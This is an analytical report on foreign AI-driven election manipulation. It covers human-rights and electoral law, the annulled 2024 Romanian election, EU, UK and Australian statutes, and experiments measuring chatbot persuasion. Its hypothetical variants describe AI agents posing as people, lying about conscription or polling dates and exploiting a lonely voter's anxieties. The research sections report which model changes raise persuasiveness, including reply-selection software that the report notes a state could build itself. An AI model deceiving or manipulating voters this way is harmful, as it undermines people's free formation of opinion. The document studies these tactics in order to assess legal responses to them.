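Scholars disagree most clearly about Variants 2 and 3. If the test is concealment, State A breaks the law when a fake teacher tells the truth, but may not break it when an openly labelled agent lies about conscription. Under Wheatley's approach, the lie is clearly a violation, while the fake teacher's true statements violate the law only if the false identity is enough to make them coercive manipulation.

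Corn's answer for variant 3 is uncertain because the agents talk to voters in private. He permits open influence on the assumption that the targeted state can respond to it. State B's government can quickly rebut a lie on State A's television channel, but private conversations give it nothing to rebut. The campaign as a whole may therefore be as hard to answer as a covert one, even though each voter knows who is talking to her. The same problem arises in variant 1, but his test still permits it because the agents there don't deceive anyone.

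The false date in variant 5 comes from an openly labelled agent, so a strict concealment test would not cover it. Schmitt and Corn would probably still count it as coercion, because State A intends to change the result by keeping one side from voting, and voters who learn the true date on Monday learn it too late to vote.

Variant 4 is the hardest to forbid under any of these approaches, because State A hides only the profile and the timing. Tsagourias could object if the messages took control of how people decided, but he is mostly concerned with false or misleading information. Wheatley's "coercive manipulation" might cover the late-night messages, but only with an account of when manipulation becomes coercive. The anxious man's complaint more naturally concerns his own rights than State B's.

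## Voters' right to form opinions free of manipulation

Human rights law starts with individuals rather than states, so the anxious man in variant 4 can object to State A's late-night messages even if they didn't change the result of the referendum and State A didn't coerce State B. He would have the same complaint if a party in his own country had sent them.

But his claim would usually be against his own government, State B, for failing to protect him. A claim against State A would be harder to win. Human rights treaties mainly bind a state in how it treats people on its territory or under its control, so State A would argue that it owes him nothing.

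### Thought, opinion and expression

The main global treaty on this right is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to choose a religion or belief. Article 19 gives everyone "the right to hold opinions without interference", and EODS's *Areas of assessment* quotes it among the standards for judging elections. Interference is broader than coercion, so a voter relying on Article 19 needn't show that anyone threatened her.

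Article 19 also protects freedom of expression, which includes receiving information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict expression by law when necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting other people's rights, but they may not restrict freedom of opinion for any purpose. *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age* (Khan, 2025), written by the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, concluded that manipulating people's thinking without their consent violates this absolute right.

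An absolute right can't be balanced against anything else, so the definition of manipulation matters a great deal. If it included all careless influence, as the broadest philosophical definition does, a car salesman's flattery would violate human rights. Limiting it to influence without consent doesn't narrow it much, because politicians don't ask for consent before they make speeches. Khan's conclusion is most convincing for techniques that would work on people no matter what the message said. She also worries about the AI systems that choose what people see on online platforms, but she acknowledges that nobody fully understands how these affect opinions. Until someone does, it will be hard to say which of them violate the right.

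Article 19 also protects some of State A's messages. A voter in State B is entitled to hear the honestly labelled agents in variant 1.

### Manipulative interference with voters

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens the right to vote in genuine elections. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets it in general comments, which carry weight with courts but don't bind them. The committee's *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996) states that voters should be able to form their opinions free of "violence or threat of violence, compulsion, inducement or manipulative interference of any kind".

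The Committee thus lists manipulation separately from compulsion but wants voters protected from both. The voter who chats with the supposed retired teacher doesn't have to argue that State A coerced her. The list also includes inducement, so when a voter sells her vote, no one has to decide whether offers can coerce. The Committee also mentions referendums. It distinguishes these individual rights from the right of peoples to self-determination, on which Tsagourias bases his account of intervention. A citizen can complain to the Committee about her own rights if her country has accepted that procedure.

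The Committee doesn't define manipulative interference, however. It asks governments for criminal laws against intimidating or coercing voters and against abusive interference with registration or voting, but not against manipulation in general. These laws would cover the threats in variant 6 and probably the false date in variant 5. The Committee also insists on a free press, the freedom to campaign and respect for the results of genuine elections, so a government that took the ban on manipulation too far would violate other parts of the same document.

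### When a government must protect its voters

Article 3 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to hold elections in conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people" in choosing a legislature. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the main question before the European Court of Human Rights was whether this requires governments to defend voters against foreign influence.

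Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, then members of the British Parliament, wanted the prime minister to order an independent investigation into Russian attempts to influence British votes, including the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Two parliamentary committees had already reported on these attempts. The government thought it "almost certain" that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by spreading leaked government documents online. Ministers said they had seen no evidence that Russia had materially affected how people voted. One of the committees considered the effect "difficult – if not impossible – to assess" and didn't try. After British courts refused to hear their case, the three politicians complained to the European Court that the United Kingdom had neither investigated properly nor passed adequate laws.

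Most earlier violations of the article had involved a state's own conduct, such as keeping a candidate off the ballot. The Court now accepted that states can also have duties because of a danger from abroad. If there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will impair the "very essence" of the right to free elections, a government may have to take protective measures and keep them under review. The Court found no separate duty to investigate such interference, as there is for killings or torture. But a flagrant failure to investigate credible allegations could still breach the article, because a government that ignores them can't know what it has to protect voters from.

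The Court also held that governments may act without proof that a campaign has changed votes. It went further, writing that states need not wait until a threat is "sufficiently established and imminent". This is looser than the precedent it cited, on the dissolution of Turkey's Welfare Party, which required the danger to be established and imminent but let the state act before the party put its plans into practice. Read literally, the new wording would let a government act on much weaker evidence.

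Governments also have wide discretion over what to do. The Court saw general agreement that election interference is a serious threat, but no consensus on the remedy. It warned that there is a "very fine line" between countering disinformation and censorship, and that governments may abuse such measures to influence their own elections. It had previously condemned Russia for making organisations and individuals label themselves "foreign agents".

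The seven judges unanimously found no violation. They considered the British government's first response flawed, but found that the two parliamentary inquiries were thorough and that Parliament had since passed three relevant laws. In their view, any remaining failings didn't destroy the essence of the right. The three politicians asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, a larger panel that reconsiders a few important cases. *The Bradshaw Show* (De Naeyer, 2026) reports that the Court refused shortly before its winter break, which made the judgment final.

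According to De Naeyer, states must now act against foreign interference, but the Court has hardly defined what they must do. She also points out that the judgment doesn't cover disinformation from a country's own politicians or government. This is a large omission, since Khan reports that most information manipulation around elections is domestic.

Judge András Jakab agreed with the outcome but wanted clearer standards. In his separate opinion, he compared covert influence to secret surveillance, since the people affected usually can't find out what happened to them. Private citizens can't investigate a foreign operation. He argued that if the Court demands strong evidence that they were harmed, it should be readier to require the government to investigate. He also thinks social media users should be able to see whether an account belongs to a real person using their own name, a real person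 using a pseudonym, an organisation or a bot. Such a rule would expose the false teacher in variant 2 without anyone having to decide whether her true statements were manipulative.

The judgment would be of little use to voters in State B's referendum, because the article covers only elections to a legislature. The European Court noted that Britain's vote on EU membership fell outside it for this reason. Romania's 2024 presidential election, the vote most often cited as an example of AI-driven manipulation, falls outside it too.

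### The Romanian election

The Rio Times' *Why Romania's Court Cancelled a Presidential Election* (2026) describes Călin Georgescu as an outsider. He won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote, having relied heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. A runoff against the second-placed candidate was due on 8 December.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) gives the fullest neutral account of what happened next. The Commission advises the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, on constitutional law. Two other candidates asked Romania's Constitutional Court to annul the first round, alleging breaches of campaign finance rules and deception of voters. The court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December.

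Two days later, the authorities published declassified intelligence files. Romania's domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. According to press reports that the Commission cites, the files revealed significant foreign interference. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court reversed itself and annulled the election without a new request from any candidate. It ordered the whole process to start again, with the sitting president staying in office until voters had chosen a successor.

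The Constitutional Court gave two main reasons. First, someone had broken electoral law by using digital technologies and AI non-transparently, manipulating voters and distorting the candidates' equal chances. Second, undeclared sources had financed part of the campaign. The first reason combines two complaints. Voters who see what looks like spontaneous enthusiasm may misjudge how popular a candidate is, and rivals who follow the rules on labelling and spending are at a disadvantage. The decision didn't explicitly mention foreign interference, but it drew on information from the foreign intelligence service and referred to Romania's sovereignty. The Venice Commission inferred that the judges also saw an attack from abroad.

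In March 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it in May, defeating George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR. We can't infer from his victory how people would have voted in 2024 without the TikTok campaign, because the candidates had changed and every voter knew about the annulment by then. De Naeyer explains that the European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint because he had been running for president, not for the legislature.

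### Who paid, and what AI did

Prosecutors have since described part of the campaign's financing. monitorulcj.ro's *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată* (2026) reports that they have charged Peșchir, a Georgescu supporter, with bribing voters. They allege that he gave away $290,225 between 13 October and 27 November 2024. Of this, $251,065 went to 105 TikTok users through 868 virtual gifts, which viewers buy and send to livestreamers, who can exchange them for money. He allegedly sent the rest to two people in cryptocurrency.

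According to the prosecutors, Peșchir regularly paid influencers to promote Georgescu during long live sessions and disguised the payments as rewards for creative work. He also allegedly gave gifts to declared and potential Georgescu voters. No court has ruled on these claims. Even if all of them are true, he paid at most 107 people directly. More than two million Romanians voted for Georgescu, and bribery can't explain the votes of the many who can only have seen or heard about the videos. If the payments affected the result, they did so mainly by persuading or misleading an audience that didn't know about them.

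Some of the money may have come from a rival party. Neag (2026) writes in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* that National Liberal Party money meant for the party's own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, ended up funding a campaign for Georgescu. Kensington Communication, a communications agency involved, filed a criminal complaint in 2024, and prosecutors were still working on the case in December 2026. If this account is right, part of what looked like a foreign operation was a domestic campaign that went wrong.

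In August 2026, Romania's highest court cleared the way for Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to stand trial for actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The case concerns a separate matter, so a conviction would not settle whether anyone had manipulated voters.

In September 2026, Digi24's *Nicușor Dan a explicat „miza” raportului despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (2026) reported that President Dan's office was preparing a report on the annulment and on Russian influence. The office had not published it by the second anniversary of the annulment, according to the headline of Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). Two weeks before the anniversary, AUR presented its own report, which the president's office dismissed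 as adding nothing to the legal debate (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*).

Apart from the synchronised AI-generated posts that Bayer describes, there is little public evidence about AI's role. The Constitutional Court named AI as one of the means of manipulation, but the Venice Commission's summary of the decision doesn't identify a particular AI system or estimate how many votes AI changed. "AI" might refer to software that writes posts or makes videos, or to the system that decides which videos TikTok shows people, which played a part in every candidate's TikTok campaign. The most detailed allegations so far concern people who took money to talk to their followers. Khan, who looked at elections around the world in 2024, found that generative AI had interfered less than observers had expected. The Romanian case is therefore a good example of how a court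 may respond to suspected manipulation, but it provides little evidence of how AI can affect an election.

### How much proof an annulment needs

The Venice Commission explicitly declined to judge the Romanian decision, but others have cited its report as a verdict. *Venice Commission*, an article by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, states in its headline that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The Commission didn't reach that conclusion, though readers can by applying its standards to the case.

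The Commission's basic test is whether irregularities may have affected the outcome. It wants a high threshold, with clearly established facts that raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. But it thinks requiring proof of an actual effect would be too strict. Some countries' laws require only a possible effect, while others, apparently including Romania's, require that an effect be more likely than not. A court that acts without a request, as Romania's did, has to explain what evidence it relies on and why it is convinced.

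Irregularities in the count are the easiest to assess. If officials lost 5,000 ballots and the winner's margin was 50,000, the loss could not have changed the result. Courts can't make this comparison for a breach of campaign rules, because nobody knows how many votes the breach changed. The Commission still wants courts to be able to annul an election over a serious breach, since the rules would otherwise have no force. It expects judges who use this power to be especially open about their method. It adds that interference from abroad can do as much damage as a violation by a candidate.

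This is why the Commission objects to secret evidence. A decision to annul must state the violations and the evidence precisely, so that the candidates and the public can check it. It can't rest on classified intelligence alone, which may only provide context. The Romanian files were public by the time the judges used them, so the annulment didn't depend entirely on secret documents. But a published intelligence assessment doesn't necessarily reveal the evidence behind it. For example, readers could learn that 25,000 accounts became active but not who controlled them.

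The Commission doubts that candidates' statements could ever justify annulling an election. Campaigns exist to convince people, opponents routinely call each other's claims false, and political statements are mostly opinions that freedom of expression protects. Success on social media doesn't prove that a candidate broke any rule. The Commission therefore directs judges to the rules on campaign finance and transparency. Judges can ask who paid for the videos and whether viewers could tell, without deciding whether the videos were misleading.

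The same approach would help State B. The Commission's doubt concerns candidates, and State A isn't one, but it would still be much easier for a court to establish that a foreign government had secretly paid for the false teachers in variant 2 than that the warnings about missiles in variant 4 were exaggerated. The conscription lie in variant 3 would be harder to challenge this way, because the agents there say openly whom they work for.

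### The danger of cancelling a genuine choice

Critics of the annulment can point out that it discarded every vote, including those of people who had never opened TikTok. According to Digi24, officials in Brussels defended it, while the Kremlin and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised it. The objection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Georgescu. Hidden promotion on social media is common, so if finding some of it were enough to annul an election, a court could cancel almost any election whose winner it disliked. Judges with close ties to a government would be the most tempted to do so. The UN Human Rights Committee's requirement that states respect the results of genuine elections would then offer no protection.

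A low threshold would also give foreign states a new way to interfere. Suppose State A expects the alliance to win the referendum. It could create a few thousand clumsy fake accounts that support the alliance, make sure State B's security service discovers them, and wait for a court to cancel the vote.

Defenders of annulment reply that requiring strict proof of a campaign's effect on votes would leave voters with no protection, because that effect is so hard to measure. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this difficulty in *Bradshaw*. If courts insisted on such proof, a foreign government would know that it could do anything short of tampering with the ballots and the result would stand.

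This is a good reason not to require proof that votes changed, but it doesn't justify having no threshold. *Bradshaw* doesn't support annulling elections on weak evidence either, because the European Court was discussing protective measures, such as new laws and monitoring, when it said that governments need not wait. If a government publishes a warning about fake accounts and turns out to be wrong, people can still vote. Such warnings carry some risk, because ministers might release only the intelligence that hurts their opponents. But a mistaken annulment does far more harm, which another election doesn't undo.

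Asking whether the outcome might have been different isn't enough of a safeguard by itself, as the Romanian election shows. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second and third candidates in the first round, so even a very weak campaign might have changed who reached the runoff. Georgescu, however, finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, so only a much stronger campaign could have made the difference between his reaching the runoff and missing it. In a close race, almost any irregularity could have affected the outcome, so the protection comes from the Commission's other requirement, that the court clearly establish what happened and who broke which rule.

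State B could most easily meet both requirements in variant 5, because officials could count the people who came to vote on Monday and compare their number with the margin of victory. Norway's constitution has a similar rule for parliamentary elections. Two thirds of parliament can order a new election if an extraordinary event has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting, and the Venice Commission notes that such events include cyber-attacks and disinformation campaigns. The rule applies only when people were prevented from voting, so it would not help someone who voted No because she believed the lie about conscription.

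## Statutes that ban manipulative or deceptive influence

Human rights bodies want governments to protect voters from manipulation but haven't defined the term. A legislature that wants to punish manipulation has to define it, because people need to know what they may not do. The European Union has passed a law that covers AI systems regardless of who runs them, while the United Kingdom and Australia have passed laws that cover people acting for foreign powers, whatever technology they use.

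### The European ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies both to companies that supply a system and to whoever uses it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explains how the European Commission interprets each condition of the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

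The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, hardly matter for text messages. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

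The word "purposefully" is misleading, because the ban can apply even if no person intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because its training rewards manipulation. State A's officials therefore couldn't escape the ban by saying that nobody told the model to send the late-night messages. The Commission is more lenient about false statements that a model makes by accident, unless the model is deployed in a sensitive context such as an election.

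Next, the technique must have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must come from an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision, which the Commission takes to include forming opinions and beliefs. Authorities would normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but when manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider the particular person instead. This helps the anxious man in variant 4, since an average voter might be unaffected by a late message about missile ranges.

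For the ban to apply, people must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission accepts sufficient indications that a changed decision is likely, so authorities wouldn't have to prove how someone would otherwise have voted. The Act's wording, "causing them to take a decision", sounds stricter, and the Court of Justice might require authorities to meet that standard.

### Is a changed vote a significant harm?

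Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Wider harm to society can add to these, but the effects on individuals must still be significant. Under the guidelines, authorities should read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

Political messages can meet this condition if they lead to violence. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that incites people to attack minorities. Lies that start riots during an election could also qualify. Germany has discussed such lies as a possible case of unlawful intervention.

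An ordinary changed vote is much harder to count as harm. If the lie about conscription persuades a man to vote No, his health and savings are unchanged. An authority could argue that he and his country are worse off outside the alliance, but it would then be deciding the question that the referendum was supposed to settle.

A stronger argument is that losing an informed vote is harmful whatever the result. The guidelines offer some support for this, since they list elections among the contexts where false output is likely to have serious consequences and note that the Act aims to protect democracy. But if every distorted vote were a significant harm, the harm condition would be redundant in election cases. A court that reads the ban narrowly would probably reject the argument.

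Psychological harm seems easier to establish if weeks of messages make the anxious man ill. However, the guidelines require the distorted behaviour to cause the harm, and his illness would come from the messages rather than from voting No. The Commission's examples don't apply this requirement strictly, so it is unclear whether his illness would count. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, but it doesn't protect the lonely man. The guidelines exclude loneliness from that ban because anyone can be lonely, but say that Article 5(1)(a) may cover exploiting it.

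### What counts as lawful persuasion

According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions, but it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it. The Commission contrasts two systems that read customers' emotions. One does so with their knowledge, to give them better support. The other does so secretly, to offer them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. State A's late-night messages resemble the second system.

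Other parts of the guidelines fit commerce better than politics. They describe persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties", but a political party that asks wealthy voters to accept higher taxes isn't manipulating them, even if they don't benefit.

The Commission also treats compliance with other laws as a sign that persuasion is lawful. The EU's rules on online political advertising forbid profiling based on sensitive categories of data. They allow other targeting with personal data only if the advertiser collected the data from the person and has explicit consent, which State A is unlikely to seek from the anxious man.

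### Status and enforcement

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. An amending regulation of July 2026 added two bans to Article 5, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains. They cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and have applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine for breaching any ban in Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

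Enforcement has barely begun. Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories rather than elections. No authority appears to have used the AI Act's article on banned practices to penalise anyone for manipulating voters.

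Collecting a fine from State A would be difficult in any case. The article might have more effect on the company whose model State A uses, because the Commission expects suppliers to take reasonable measures against misuse they can foresee.

### The British offence

*Foreign interference* (2023), an offence under the United Kingdom's National Security Act, has three elements. The first is a link to a foreign power. The second is prohibited conduct, which means coercion, misrepresentation or anything that is already a crime. The third is an "interference effect", such as interfering with how someone takes part in an election or referendum. The effect doesn't have to occur, as long as the person intends it or is reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

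The Act defines coercion broadly, to include causing financial loss, damaging a reputation and placing "undue spiritual pressure" on someone. The person threatened needn't be the one whose vote is at stake, so the definition fits the case of the bus driver and his sister. Parliament listed misrepresentation separately instead of counting lies as coercion.

A misrepresentation can be about who is speaking or why, and it can consist entirely of true information presented misleadingly. In his *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025), the barrister Jonathan Hall concludes that the offence covers deepfakes, troll farms and foreign campaigns that pose as the concerns of ordinary citizens. It doesn't cover a campaign that makes people distrust the authorities, unless prosecutors can link that distrust to a further effect, such as keeping voters at home.

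The operators of the false teachers in variant 2 could therefore go to prison, even though Britain's 2022 statement on coercion between states doesn't include false identities among its election examples. A criminal court can convict the operators without deciding whether anyone coerced the United Kingdom.

### The Australian offences

Australia's foreign interference offences, which date from 2018, apply only if a person acts for or with a foreign government or similar body, or if such a body directs, funds or supervises the conduct. The person must intend to influence a political process or the exercise of a democratic right, or be reckless about doing so. The conduct must also involve a threat of serious harm, a demand with menaces, deception or secrecy. Covert or deceptive behaviour in "any part of the conduct" meets this last requirement, according to the offence as quoted by the law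 firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers. The maximum sentence is 20 years for intentional interference and 15 for reckless interference.

This goes further than British law, because secrecy is enough even if nobody says anything misleading. A separate offence covers trying to influence a particular person's vote without disclosing the foreign link. If a foreign government pays a woman to send her neighbours accurate articles about a referendum, she could commit this offence just by not mentioning who pays her. The Department of Home Affairs' *Countering Foreign Interference in Australia* counts secret or deceptive activity as foreign interference only if it is also detrimental to Australia's interests, which the offence of covertly influencing voters does not require.

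Australian law also punishes preparation. Hall describes the case of Di Sanh Duong, a local politician who was convicted in 2023. Duong had arranged a donation to a Melbourne hospital to cultivate a federal minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. He had not yet tried to influence any of the minister's decisions.

### What each law would catch

The table assumes that State B has adopted each law. "Enough" means the feature satisfies the law's conduct requirement, not that it proves the whole offence.

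| | EU, Article 5(1)(a) | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Not a listed technique | Enough | Enough if the harm is serious or there is a demand |
| Deception | Enough | Enough if a person knows or intends it | Enough, even if reckless |
| Concealment | Common, not necessary | Only if it misleads | Enough |
| Impaired judgement | Necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
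| Foreign direction | Not necessary | Foreign link necessary, but not contact | Direction, funding or another foreign link necessary |
| 1. Labelled and truthful | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| 2. Truthful under false identities | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 3. False claims, honest label | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Psychological weak points | Doubtful | Perhaps for the lonely man | Possibly |
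| 5. False voting date | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Threats against voters | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The doubts about European law come mainly from the harm condition. In variant 4, a British prosecutor could argue that three weeks of friendly attention misrepresented the agent's purpose, and an Australian prosecutor could argue that the hidden profiling was covert.

The laws also differ on falsehoods that a model invents. Suppose an agent makes up the false polling date without any official knowing. Under British law, the person making a misrepresentation must know that it is misleading or intend it to be, so there may be nobody to convict. Australian prosecutors could argue that the officials were reckless. The European ban doesn't depend on human intention, but State B would still have to show significant harm.

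Both criminal laws are more likely to reach contractors than officials, who can stay in State A. Hall mentions digital marketers who run deceptive campaigns and deliberately ignore the state behind them.

### The free-speech objection

To comply with a ban on false polling dates, a speaker only has to check the date. A ban on manipulation as such gives much less guidance, because nearly every effective speech plays on hopes or fears. A cautious charity might drop an accurate but alarming message about war rather than risk a fine, and voters would miss that information, perhaps without knowing it.

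Even the narrower British offence raises this problem. Hall observes that politicians routinely present true facts with as much "spin" as possible, which can imply something untrue. He is concerned about the effect on journalists and think tanks that work on foreign policy. He also warns that prosecuting a rabbi or imam merely for urging a congregation to vote for politicians who support Israel or Gaza would be an egregious interference with free expression. The Attorney General must approve every prosecution, and Hall thinks prosecutors have generally used similar discretion well in terrorism cases, but he admits this is limited comfort to people who worry that they are breaking the law. Sorial, Morris and Greste (2025), in *Foreign Interference and the Incremental Chilling of Free Speech*, raise a similar concern about Australia's strategy.

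A broad ban could also discourage useful applications of AI. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026) notes that generative AI can translate political information and help organisations with little money reach marginalised communities. Like State A's campaign, these uses tailor messages to people.

Supporters of a ban can answer that the law already punishes fraud, even though honest sellers exaggerate too, and that courts learn to tell fraud from exaggeration. They can add that the European ban's harm condition is a safeguard. But this condition protects political speech by excluding most political manipulation from the ban. If legislators removed it for elections, governments could use the ban to censor their opponents.

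The British and Australian laws limit the danger by requiring a foreign link, which excludes most domestic campaigning. One defence of this requirement is that a foreign government has no right to take part secretly in another country's vote. However, the laws usually don't cover the same tactics when a domestic party uses them.

### Disclosure instead of prohibition

A legislature could instead require speakers to reveal who sent a message, who paid for it and whether a machine wrote it. The message would remain available, and officials wouldn't have to judge whether it was fair.

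Several laws already require disclosure. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, suppliers must design chatbots so that people learn they are talking to an AI system, and users of AI must label deepfakes. These duties have applied since August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU's political advertising rules also require advertisers to disclose that they target people and to describe the main criteria they use. Britain requires people who carry out political influence work under an arrangement with a foreign power to register. Failing to register is an offence, but Hall stresses that the scheme doesn't prohibit the work.

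Disclosure would be most useful in variant 2, where the only false information is about who is speaking. But under the AI Act's chatbot rule, the voter would learn that the retired teacher is a machine, not that State A is using it. In variant 4, State A would have to disclose its name, the profile, and how it used the profile. Disclosure can't replace the bans on threats and false polling dates.

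A disclosure requirement won't make a government label its secret campaign. It still helps prosecutors, because a failure to register is easier to prove than an effect on voters. It also separates honest foreign speakers from the rest.

Disclosure also burdens free speech. Some people need anonymity to criticise a powerful government safely, and Russia has used the label "foreign agent" to stigmatise its critics. A duty that covers governments and paid campaigns, but not private citizens who write under a pseudonym, would avoid much of this burden. Even then, a label protects voters only if it changes how they weigh the message. The Commission accepts that some people may be deceived despite a label, and says Article 5 could still apply if the harm is significant enough.

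## How far AI conversations shift opinions

Researchers have tested how persuasive chatbots are, and whether labels work, in experiments where tens of thousands of people discussed politics with a language model. In most of these experiments, participants rate a political statement or a candidate, chat with a model that argues for one side, and then give a second rating. A randomly chosen control group has no such conversation, so a difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the conversation.

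### What a ten-point shift means

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with adults in the United Kingdom. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the strongest available in May 2025. The researchers count 76,977 participants across three experiments, but the version published in *Science* reports 42,357 people, so many must have taken part more than once.

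Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement is 50 in the control group and 60 among people who talked to the model, the effect is ten points. Everyone could have moved by ten points, or a fifth of them could have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. A ten-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30, for example, still disagrees with the statement.

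The persuasive conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. They lasted about nine minutes and seven turns, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
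| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message written by it | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
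| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but they differ in their post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds. OpenAI's changes to that stage raised the model's persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Much smaller organisations could build the software that picks replies. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points for commercial models. State A could therefore probably build a persuasive agent itself, without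 an account that an American company could close.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers tried giving models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, training models on such answers along with facts like age and political party, and using all of this information to pick replies. None added as much as one point. One reason may be that any chatbot adapts to what a person types, so a model without a profile soon catches up.

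The result is also weak evidence about variant 4, because the researchers tailored arguments to people's opinions and backgrounds, not to their psychological weak points. Evidence on personalisation is also mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which messages tailored to a psychological profile persuaded people significantly better than untailored ones.

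### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies to use. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques that human campaigners use did worse than this plain instruction, such as moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

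Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the experimental conditions. This is strong evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about the conversations with more claims, such as the model sounding like an expert, might explain part of the effect.

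Many of the claims were false. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings largely matched those of professionals, judged 81 percent of the claims across all the conversations to be accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims more likely appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

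These results make variants 1 and 3 harder to tell apart. Officials in State A who wanted only true statements might still get many false ones just by asking the model for as much evidence as possible. They would not have intended any particular falsehood, but if they had read these results, they would have had good reason to expect falsehoods.

The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Models in these conditions made about 22 claims per conversation, almost 30 percent of them inaccurate.

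### Opinions about candidates

People usually hold firmer views on a presidential candidate than on an issue like zoning rules. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

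More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is well below the average effect in the British experiments on policy issues, as one would expect so late in a campaign between two famous candidates. Lin and colleagues still found larger effects in all three countries than researchers usually measure for video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

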